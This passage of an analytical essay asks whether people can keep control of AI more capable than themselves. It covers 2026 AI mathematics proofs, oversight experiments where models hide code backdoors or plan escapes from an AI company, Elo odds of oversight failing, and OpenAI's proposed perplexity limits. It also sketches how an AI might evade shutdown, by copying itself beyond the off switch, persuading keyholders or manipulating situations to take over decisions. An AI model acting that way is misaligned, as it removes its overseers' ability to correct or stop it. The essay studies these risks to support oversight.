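People might also keep pace by working with machines. In 2005 two American amateurs using ordinary computers won a chess tournament open to any mixture of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, took this as evidence that a good way of working with a computer could matter more than skill at chess. That advantage seems to have largely disappeared as programs have improved. In correspondence chess, where players may consult programs for days, almost all games at the top level now end in draws. There is no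 good recent evidence that a human-machine team beats the best programs playing alone.

The same pattern appears outside chess. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that teams of people and AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. Teams tended to outperform the better partner when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI. A weaker partner can still help by spotting the stronger one's mistakes, but only if it can distinguish those mistakes from good decisions it doesn't understand.

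### How far mathematicians understand the proofs of 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis implies that prime numbers never stray too far from their expected distribution (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. It ran to about 17 million lines, likely more Lean code than humans had ever written (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

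Mathematicians usually need months to check a proof of this importance, but several checking programs had accepted this one by the next day. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that one of these programs, written independently of Lean's own checker, went through the 1,484,729 declarations the theorems depend on and found no errors.

So people learned in about a day that the hypothesis was true, but learning why is taking longer. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true." Alpöge didn't publish a version in ordinary language. According to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), it would have been about 60,000 pages long, and Alpöge's original figure of 250,000 was a joke.

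Mathematicians have made progress since then. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components. Roughly, the proof first shows that certain sums over primes cannot exceed a limit, and then that any exception to the hypothesis would make them exceed it. The second step uses well-understood methods, so most of the difficulty is in the first.

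By 22 November Rubinstein had written, with the help of three AI systems, a 265-page draft explaining the proof for the original hypothesis. The draft still depended on 13 statements that it did not prove. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a Lean proof of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes how hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about the proof.

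*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the proof's ideas to take years. That wouldn't show that the proof is beyond human understanding. Experts needed about three years to work through Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which he posted in 2002 and 2003, although it was far shorter and written by a human.

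People understand some AI proofs much faster than others. In May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to a geometry conjecture from 1946, and a week later human researchers had adapted its main technique to disprove another major conjecture, The Decoder reports. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) finds large differences in how far people have "digested" three results announced on 20 November. The most digested, about the motion of an idealised fluid, had a proof that people could read. The second, about more realistic fluids, followed a strategy experts had expected but still needed a properly written account. Tao ranks the Riemann proof as the least digested.

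A readable account can also mislead. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's September result on fluids does not match the written proof. Someone who studied the written proof would therefore learn a different argument from the one the computer checked.

AI can also help people check human work. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page proof attempt that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people using AI models had reported problems in it.

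The number of new proofs may be a bigger obstacle than the difficulty of any one of them. In October OpenAI released 377 results, most from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine report that Torres summarises. If experts needed three years for each major proof, they would have to choose which ones to understand and take the rest on trust. McBurnett reports that Tao has argued that mathematicians should give less prestige to proving something first and more to explaining proofs.

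The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede would go further. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that a proof should contain ideas that people can grasp and share. Traditionally, a mathematician could in principle check a proof herself without trusting anyone, whereas someone who accepts a proof because a program approved it is relying on testimony. This describes well what mathematicians would lose, but the loss doesn't make the result less useful, since hundreds of theorems that assumed the Riemann hypothesis now hold, whether or not anyone understands why.

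### Work at which people are still ahead

AI has succeeded in mathematics partly because a computer can check the answers, which isn't possible for much other work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI, the research group where she works. All six models fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees on every task. Measured against that standard, graders gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 an average of 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

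The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings in their own results. They also preferred their own output to better human work. However, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. One organisation's tasks are a small sample, and its staff know better than any model what their employer wants. But an overseer needs much the same judgement about what is important, so people's lead in it is useful.

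People may find it harder to say where they are still ahead of AI. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 still fell well behind people on important parts of many tasks. Mollick says these gaps are harder to describe because they no longer consist of simple errors. Even experts have trouble predicting how long such gaps will last. According to Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Tao said in October 2026 that the Riemann hypothesis was out of AI's reach and that people and AI together might make more progress on it around 2050. Alpöge and Claude proved it five weeks later.

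### Could people strengthen their minds?

If AI keeps improving, people could try to improve too. The easiest way is to use AI as an assistant. Anthropic reported that its staff added 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI can do, estimated how much more research this represents. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, a standard economic model gives:

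increase in research output = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with him. AI may write longer code for the same job, or code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. If the new code were 1.83 times as long for the same job, a rough estimate Kwa takes from an earlier trial, the increase would fall to about 2.1.

People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In that trial, which METR ran in early 2025, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR thinks AI probably helps developers more now than it did then, but it had trouble measuring the gain because many developers refused to work without AI (METR, 2026).

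**Brain-computer interfaces** read brain activity and turn it into commands for a computer. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues reported that an implant let a woman who could no longer speak clearly produce 62 words a minute, with about one word in four wrong. Ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words a minute. Implants like this restore lost abilities, and none has made a healthy person think faster. Adding electrodes may not do so either, according to *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, because more electrodes can record more signals, but the person still has to form the next thought, and that may not speed up to match.

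**Genetic selection** means choosing among embryos created by IVF, using genetic scores that partly predict intelligence. Ehud Karavani and colleagues (2019) estimated that picking the highest-scoring of ten embryos would raise IQ by about 2.5 points on average with the scores available then. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom calculated in 2014 that a perfect genetic score would raise it by about 11.5 points. Better scores could bring the gain closer to that limit, but a child conceived today won't turn 20 until 2047.

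**Brain emulation** would copy the structure of a brain into a computer and run it there. It's the only one of these methods that could in principle make human thought thousands of times faster, but it's the furthest off. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram leaves out much of what determines how each neuron responds. Even a successful emulation would help the original person only indirectly, because only the copy would think faster.

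AI is improving now, long before most of these methods could help. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how quickly the company's models are improving at well-specified tasks. METR put the rate at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). One index of benchmark scores implied that the past year's progress would have taken roughly two years at the earlier rate. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration.

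These numbers warrant caution. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning. The same index gave a speed-up of only 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. But the comparison with genetic selection doesn't depend on the exact figure. Even at 1.3 times the earlier rate, AI would make 26 years' worth of such progress by the time an embryo selected today turned 20.

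### Keeping up or handing over the thinking

AI assistance is the only current method of keeping pace that improves as quickly as AI does, because the improvement comes from the AI. This makes it hard to say whether an assisted person has kept up. Someone who uses a calculator hands over the arithmetic, but she chooses the sum and would probably notice an absurd answer. She may not notice a bad answer if she lets an AI choose the problem, solve it and judge the result.

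Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students to test how help from AI affects learning. Students who could use an ordinary AI chatbot scored 48% higher on practice maths problems than those who couldn't. When they later took an exam without the chatbot, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

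Experienced professionals may lose skills too. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in about 28% of examinations. Afterwards, they did so in about 22% of the examinations they performed without AI. The study wasn't a randomised experiment, so something else may explain the drop, but the result gives reason to doubt that experts used to AI assistance can take over when it fails.

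People can also use AI in ways that build their own understanding. In *An experimental AI-math challenge*, Tao (2026) invited mathematicians to try using AI to deepen, rather than replace, human understanding of a problem in number theory. A mathematician has kept up with the Riemann proof if she studies it with Claude until she can explain it at a blackboard and find a mistake in it without Claude's help. An official who approves an AI's plans because the last hundred worked is relying on the AI's thinking, and although he could still refuse the next plan, he would have no reason of his own to do so.

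## How much smarter can a machine be before people lose control of it?

People who expect AI to end up in charge often argue from ability alone:

1. When two parties want different things, the more intelligent one usually prevails.
2. AI will become much more intelligent than people.
3. So people will lose control to AI.

AI is still worse than people at some work, though it is catching up. Even if it became better at everything, people would lose control of it only if the more intelligent side usually prevails. Even if that is true, it is unclear how far ahead a machine would have to be.

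AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* gives a longer version of this argument ("x-risk" means existential risk, such as human extinction). In it, people hand most decisions to AI because it makes them better, faster or more cheaply, much as they may soon let cars drive themselves. AI systems also manipulate situations to take over decisions that nobody gave them. People no longer control the future once AI makes most decisions.

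### Does the more intelligent party usually prevail?

Stuart Russell calls this worry the gorilla problem. Millions of years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans. Gorillas are far stronger than people, but people have hunted them and cleared much of their forest. Mountain gorillas have recovered from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than 1,000 because people decided to protect them.

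People have advantages over AI that gorillas never had over humans, since people design AI, test it and hold a switch that could stop it. Human intelligence also took a long time to turn into power. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and for nearly all of that time humans had brains much like those of people today but were little threat to gorillas. They became a threat after they developed tools, farming and large societies. An AI model might gain power faster, because it starts with much of what people have written down.

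Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has said the only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. At a conference in August 2025, he suggested giving AI something like a maternal instinct so that it would still care about people once it was smarter than them.

A baby can influence its mother because she cares about it, but it can't make her do what she has decided against. Its cry can get her out of bed at night, but if she thinks it needs an injection, she will take it to the doctor however loudly it objects. Evolution produced her concern over millions of years, whereas developers can't yet be sure of giving a model any particular aim. If Hinton's plan worked, people might be safe and happy, but they wouldn't control the machine looking after them.

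Clever people often work for less clever ones. A physicist may know far more than the official who funds her laboratory, but he can close it because the law gives him control of its budget, and the courts and the police would back him if she refused to leave. The gap in intelligence between them is also small. She can't do a year's thinking overnight, make a thousand copies of herself or persuade every guard to let her stay.

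Even human employees sometimes escape their employers' control. Nick Leeson, a trader at the British bank Barings, hid his losses in an account that his managers didn't examine properly. By the time they found out, in February 1995, he had lost £827 million, and the bank collapsed. His managers could have stopped him at any time in the previous two years if they had understood what he was doing.

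Small armies have sometimes conquered large empires. In November 1532, Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa, although he had an army of tens of thousands nearby. Pizarro's men had steel, horses and the advantage of surprise, the empire had just been through a civil war, and thousands of local people later joined the Spaniards. The Spaniards weren't more intelligent than the Incas, so the conquest is poor evidence that intelligence decides who wins. But a superintelligent machine that was good at inventing weapons or recruiting allies could gain similar advantages.

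### Intelligence without a wish to dominate

Yann LeCun objects that being intelligent and wanting to dominate are different things. He points out that the smartest people seldom seek power. In his view, the desire to dominate evolved in social animals such as chimpanzees, which compete for rank within a group, and machines won't have it unless somebody builds it in.

LeCun may be right about where the wish to dominate comes from, but a machine could take control from people without that wish, as a side effect of pursuing something else. People cleared gorillas' forests to get farmland, timber and minerals, not to dominate gorillas. LeCun proposes designing machines with built-in guardrails that limit how they pursue their goals. That might work, but safety would then depend on engineering that nobody has yet shown to be reliable in very capable systems, rather than on the nature of intelligence.

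His objection also doesn't apply when people hand over decisions voluntarily. A company that let AI set its prices, hire its staff and choose its investments could lose control of its own business, even if the software had no goal of taking control. AI Impacts quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in 2014 that direct human control becomes harder once machines do nearly all productive work, including management and the design of new machines.

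AI Impacts also gives the objection that people already own software that is far better than they are at particular tasks, and this doesn't seem to have taken away their power. A satellite navigation system makes hundreds of small decisions during a drive, but the driver still chooses where to go.

This is reassuring about software whose results the owner can judge, as a driver who asked for Leeds can tell whether she has arrived there. In a passage that AI Impacts quotes, Ajeya Cotra, now a researcher at METR, describes an owner who can't judge. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to choose an adult to run it from many applicants. He can't tell from interviews, trial work or references which of them would look after his interests and which only seem likely to. He would still own the company, but what happened to it would depend mostly on the person he hired.

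### What a gap in ability does to the odds

Chess players measure gaps in ability with the Elo system, which gives each player a rating and predicts results from the difference between two ratings. If the weaker player is d points behind, that player's expected share of the points is:

expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point.

| Rating gap (d) | Weaker player's expected share |
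|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 200 | 24% |
| 400 | 9% |
| 800 | 1% |
| 1,200 | 0.1% |

In chess, each extra 400 points of rating difference multiplies the odds against the weaker player by ten. A good club player rated 1900 could expect about a third of a point from 100 games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of 2882.

The weaker side's chances fall smoothly as the gap widens, so the formula gives no point at which control suddenly ends. How large a gap is safe depends partly on how often the contest takes place. If people had a 99% chance of winning each of 100 independent contests with a machine, they would have only a 37% chance of winning them all.

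A starting advantage can make up for a gap. If the weaker player gets a head start worth b rating points, the gap in the formula shrinks from d to d − b. A player 800 points behind would then expect:

- 9% of the points with a head start worth 400
- 50% with one worth 800
- 91% with one worth 1,200.

In January 2016 Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best chess players in the world, played four games against the chess program Komodo. He had a different head start in each game, such as an extra pawn. He drew three and lost the fourth. If Komodo had started without its queen, he would almost certainly have won all four.

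An off-switch gives people a large advantage, because using it ends the contest however good the machine's position is. They don't have to match the machine's plans, but they do have to notice a problem in time and be able and willing to stop every copy. People also start with control of the power stations and chip factories, and with the law on their side.

But a machine might be able to cancel its handicap, whereas Komodo couldn't put its missing piece back on the board. The machine could copy itself to computers that the off switch doesn't reach, or become so useful that nobody dares to switch it off. A fixed head start also helps less as the gap grows. If people's advantages gave them an even chance against one machine, the same advantages would give them a 9% chance against a machine 400 points stronger.

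In some contests, extra intelligence stops helping after a certain point. A careful child can draw at noughts and crosses against any opponent, including a superintelligence. People could try to make shutting the machine down as simple as possible, for instance by putting a mechanical circuit breaker in a locked room. The machine's best chance of staying on would then be to persuade somebody with a key, and extra intelligence may keep improving its persuasion past the point where it stops helping in simpler contests.

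### Experiments on overseeing a stronger model

If people can't follow what a strong AI model is doing, they might have a weaker model that they trust watch it. Researchers call this "scalable oversight". Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well this works by having language models play games in which one model, the "Houdini", tried to get around oversight and another, the "Guard", tried to stop it.

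Engels and colleagues calculated two Elo ratings for every model, one as Guard and one as Houdini, based on how often each Guard beat each Houdini. They compared these with the model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The last column of the table shows the projected success rate of oversight if the Houdini were 400 points ahead in general ability.

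| Game | What the Houdini tries to do | Effect of greater general ability | Projected success of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Avoid detection as the one secret killer among five villagers | Both roles improved, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Convince a judge, who is the Guard, while another debater argues the opposite | Judges improved, debaters stayed level | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a fault in a program that still passes its tests | Houdinis improved much faster than Guards | 10.0% |
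| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | Guards improved, Houdinis stayed about level | 9.4% |

Debate seems to have gone best, but its 51.7% is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. In general, projected success fell as the gap widened. Engels and colleagues made these projections by fitting lines to the ratings and assuming that the lines continue.

The measured results are more mixed than the projections. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest Houdinis did not do significantly better than 50% against the weakest Guards. Stronger Houdinis did better mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to fool a Guard. In three of the four games, greater ability helped the Guard more than the Houdini. Engels and colleagues conclude that people should look for kinds of oversight where the overseer starts ahead and gains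 more from greater ability than the system it oversees.

Developers might also close a large gap in steps. A trusted model would oversee a slightly stronger one, which would then oversee a stronger one still. The projections in the table assume the best number of steps for each game. Adding steps makes each contest easier for the overseer, but every step has to succeed.

Suppose the final model is 400 Elo points ahead of the first overseer, but the task gives overseers a 400-point head start. Under the Elo formula, oversight in a single step has a 50% chance of success. With two steps of 200 points, each has a 76% chance, so both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, the chance that all succeed falls to 52% because there are more opportunities to fail. Without the head start, a single step would succeed 9% of the time and two steps only 6%.

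These games differ greatly from real oversight. All the players were AI models, so the results don't measure how well people would do as Guards. The Houdinis misbehaved because they were instructed to, and many of their backdoors would have been obvious to a person. In Wargames, each side sent a list of planned actions to a third model, which made up what happened and decided after five rounds whether the AI had escaped. Writing an escape plan is much easier than carrying one out. On the other hand, real debaters might secretly cooperate to mislead the judge, and the Debate game was designed on the assumption that they wouldn't.

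### A proof that no test for harm can be perfect

People could avoid a contest with a dangerous program if they could recognise it before running it. In "Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" (2021), the computer scientist Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether running it would harm people.

Their proof relies on Turing's result that no program can correctly predict, for every program P, whether P will ever stop. Suppose a perfect harm checker existed. For any P, someone could write a second program that runs P in a sealed simulation, where it can't affect anything, and launches a missile if P finishes. The second program is harmful exactly when P stops, so the harm checker could reveal whether any P stops, which Turing proved impossible.

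A program that contains the checker makes the contradiction easier to see. It has three instructions:

1. Run the harm checker on this program.
2. If the answer is "harmful", do nothing.
3. If the answer is "harmless", launch a missile.

Either answer would be wrong. A program can contain a copy of its own text, so someone could write this one if the checker existed.

The proof doesn't depend on how intelligent the program is. It applies as much to payroll software, which companies manage to control, as to a superintelligence. It therefore can't be used to determine how much smarter than people a machine must be before control becomes impossible.

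It also rules out only a checker that is right about every program. A checker that answers "don't know" when it can't decide would avoid the contradiction, and a cautious overseer could refuse to run anything the checker didn't clear. In 2009 researchers in Australia finished a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. They could do this for one particular program because they had written it with the proof in mind. An engineer can also make sure that a program stops by limiting its number of steps, or can cut its power without predicting what it will do.

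Nobody has a comparable proof for a leading AI model, with its billions of trained weights. An overseer who ran only programs with such a proof couldn't use these models. This is a serious practical problem, but it comes from how developers build AI today, and Alfonseca's theorem doesn't show that it is permanent.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit the gap

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on how far superintelligence may exceed people. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that AI should "maximize human empowerment", and that this is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it.

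*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The second is that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold.

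Altman and Brockman argue that an AI far beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control", even if it were perfectly aligned (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

The measure they suggest is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. After pre-training, a model gives a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. To score it, developers look at the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next:

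loss = −(average of ln p)

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist argued for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and published the company's own scores.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's internal code, which the company had kept out of its training data. Models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects more transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded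 MIRI, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

The proposal leaves out most of what would make a limit binding. Constantin notes that it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen if one didn't. In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), the education researcher Stephen Downes more bluntly calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way" of announcing that there are no limits. Faisal points out that Altman and Brockman also don't mention a role for government. On the same day, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published proposals for legislation to slow the development of the most advanced AI.

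Altman and Brockman argue for shared rules mainly because a company that is careful on its own falls behind. That is a good reason for an agreement, but it would also give companies a reason to break one that nobody enforced.

Perplexity also measures only pre-training, although later training can add a great deal of ability. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. A cap set at GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a similar point on 4 December. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. Kaplan warned that capping only pre-training would lead companies to do more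 reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for high-scoring outputs, and that this might be more dangerous.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much a cap could slow progress. With perplexity held fixed, reasoning models with published weights still improved about half as fast as the best such models did overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' models behaved the same way, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they would, especially if the cap led companies to put all their effort into other kinds of training.

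Comparing companies is difficult too. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. If two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 12, the one that splits it into 12 tokens has an average loss per token of 1.0, while the one that splits it into 16 has an average of 0.75 and looks much more advanced. Companies could fix this by calculating the loss per character. They would still have to agree on a test passage and keep it out of everyone's training data, and each company currently uses its own private code.

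Some critics of the measure still want companies to publish it. Don't Worry About the Vase calls it highly useful despite its faults, especially for following one company's models over time. It also quotes Cotra's view that the measure is a natural thing to track and set limits on. Outsiders can't yet check the figures. Kaplan's reply suggested placing independent evaluators inside the companies, which neither of OpenAI's essays proposed.

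Perplexity is also an odd measure of how far AI exceeds people. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues tested how well people predict the next token and found that even fairly small language models did better. By that measure AI passed humans years ago, when it was still far behind them at almost everything else.

OpenAI proposes that before crossing the first threshold, developers should have to show that they can still monitor what their models do. Outside evaluators could test this by secretly training a model to misbehave, then counting how often the developer's monitors caught it.

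## Does ruling people require their consent?

An AI could be far more capable than people and still depend on them to mine its metals, make its chips and repair its power lines. People might then keep their freedom by refusing to work for it, even if they couldn't match its intelligence.

In about 1548, the French judge Étienne de La Boétie asked in *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* how one man could tyrannise a million. He argued that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, so his subjects must supply the eyes that spy on them and the arms that beat them. He concluded that if they resolved "to serve no more", they would be free at once, without having to fight him.

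Two centuries later, the philosopher David Hume wrote in *Of the First Principles of Government* that "Force is always on the side of the governed". Rulers therefore have to rely on opinion, such as the belief that they have a right to power or that their government benefits people. Fear can't be the whole explanation, because one man can't hurt many people by himself. People fear a tyrant because they expect others to obey him. Hume was also more exact than La Boétie about whose obedience matters. A Roman emperor could make his ordinary subjects obey against their will, but he had to persuade his guards.

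The American political scientist Gene Sharp turned this into a strategy in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). He listed what a ruler's power consists of, including people who obey, their skills, money and materials, and the ability to punish. All of these depend on cooperation, so people can weaken a ruler with strikes, boycotts and disobedience. Applied to AI, the argument runs:

1. A ruler's power comes from the cooperation of the people ruled.
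2. People can withdraw their cooperation.
3. So an AI could not control people who refused to cooperate.

### Cooperation under threat

Even if this argument works, it shows that rulers need cooperation, which is different from consent. A shopkeeper who pays protection money to a gang is cooperating, but she hasn't consented, because the gang will burn down her shop if she refuses. Hume made a similar point about people who stay in the country where they were born. He compared them to a man who was carried onto a ship while asleep and would drown if he left. Staying aboard doesn't mean the man has agreed to obey the captain.

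La Boétie called servitude voluntary, but he knew that it often starts with violence. He excused nations that lose a war, and thought that the children of people who first submit to force obey out of habit. Those children have resigned themselves to a ruler or never imagined life without one, and neither is consent.

Refusing to obey also works much better in large numbers. Suppose a ruler's police can arrest 10,000 people. If 10,000 refuse, they can all expect to go to prison, but if a million refuse, each faces a 1% risk. Even if everyone is willing to join a million others, they might all stay at home because nobody wants to go first. A ruler can therefore survive without the support of most people, as long as they can't organise.

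### How often mass refusal works

In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Chenoweth and Stephan (2008) compared all the major violent and nonviolent resistance campaigns they could find between 1900 and 2006. The 323 campaigns aimed to overthrow a government or liberate a territory. According to Epicenter's *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth analysed nearly 160 variables, including who took part and how strong the state was. About 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

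Chenoweth and Stephan think nonviolent campaigns do better partly because they attract more people and are more likely to win over a ruler's supporters. In the Philippines in 1986, part of the army turned against President Ferdinand Marcos, and other troops would not attack the crowds protecting the rebels. Marcos fled within days. In Burma in 1988, enormous crowds also filled the streets, but the soldiers stayed loyal and killed thousands of people, and the military kept power. The difference between the two cases fits Hume's remark about the guards.

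These figures support the idea that refusal can bring down a government, but nearly half of the nonviolent campaigns failed. The study covers only major campaigns, so it leaves out movements that rulers crushed before they could grow. People may also be more willing to protest peacefully against a government that already looks weak, which would make nonviolence seem more effective than it is. *Nonviolent resistance and its discontents*, an introduction to a special issue of the *Journal of Peace Research*, points out that success can be hard to define. Egyptians forced out President Hosni Mubarak in 2011, but the army took power again two years later.

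Refusal has become less effective since then. Peace Magazine reports Chenoweth's finding that since 2010, fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions and only 8% of violent ones have succeeded. One reason is that campaigns are smaller than in the 1980s, when the average one drew about 2% of the population.

Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, attributes the decline both to changes within the movements and to cleverer government tactics. Waging Nonviolence (2017) describes how governments keep elites loyal, infiltrate movements and divide them. Governments killed at least some participants in 92% of nonviolent campaigns after 2007, up from 80% before. But mass killings have become rarer in recent years, according to Peace Science Digest, so greater brutality probably doesn't explain the decline. AI could help governments with the subtler methods, since infiltrating a movement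 takes a lot of watching, reading and pretending, which machines can do cheaply.

### Rulers who managed without consent

In 1860 American slaveholders held nearly 4 million people in slavery. They depended on these people's work and got it by whipping them and selling their relatives. Enslaved people resisted by working slowly, breaking tools and escaping, but they made up only about a third of the population of the slave states, and free white people staffed the patrols that hunted them. In the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, about nine in ten people were enslaved. They rebelled in 1791, but it took them more than twelve years of war to end both slavery and French rule. La Boétie was wrong to think that a people could free themselves just by deciding to.

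Germany occupied Norway from 1940 to 1945 without the consent of most Norwegians. In 1942 its puppet government ordered teachers to join a Nazi-run union, and most refused. The government sent hundreds of them to a camp in the Arctic, but it had to give up its plan because it couldn't run schools without teachers. But the occupation continued for another three years.

Refusal gave the Cherokee little power. In 1835 a small group of them signed a treaty giving up the nation's land in the American South-East. More than 15,000 Cherokee signed a petition against it, but the US Senate approved the treaty anyway. In 1838 soldiers began forcing the Cherokee out, and about 4,000 died. The government wanted their land and had no use for their labour, so they could not put pressure on it by refusing to work.

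Oil can also make a government less dependent on its people. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each earned about $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Oman spent heavily on public services, and deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the rate fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept most of the money.

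Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that oil-rich autocrats share their wealth when they fear revolt. Oman's ruler, for example, faced a serious rebellion in the 1970s. If Eibl and Hertog are right, people can have some influence over a ruler who doesn't need their work, as long as they can still threaten him.

Bahrain's government had less to fear from its own people. In 2011 a large share of the population joined protests against the monarchy. Chenoweth had found that no nonviolent campaign failed once 3.5% of the population took part, but later counted Bahrain as an exception. The government got most of its income from oil. It recruited many of its police abroad and called in troops from Saudi Arabia, so the protesters had little chance of winning over the people sent to stop them.

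### What a strike costs the ruler

A refusal to work puts pressure on a ruler only if the ruler needs the work. In the simplest case:

fall in output = share of people who stop × share of essential work that people do

If people do 90% of the essential work and 30% of them stop, output falls by 27% (0.3 × 0.9). If people do only 5% of the work and machines do the rest, the same strike reduces output by 1.5%.

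| Share of essential work done by people | Fall if 30% stop | Fall if everyone stops |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27% | 90% |
| 50% | 15% | 50% |
| 5% | 1.5% | 5% |

Suppose giving in to the strikers would reduce the ruler's output by 10%. In the first two rows, the ruler would do better to give in to a strike by 30% of people than to let it continue. In the last row, the ruler would lose less by ignoring a strike than by giving in, even if everyone joined it, and the strikers would still need to eat.

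This calculation assumes that every worker matters equally. But if only a few engineers knew how to restart a power grid, they could do more damage by striking than a million shop assistants could. People doing 5% of the work might have enormous power if machines couldn't run without them. They would lose that power if the ruler could replace them within a few weeks.

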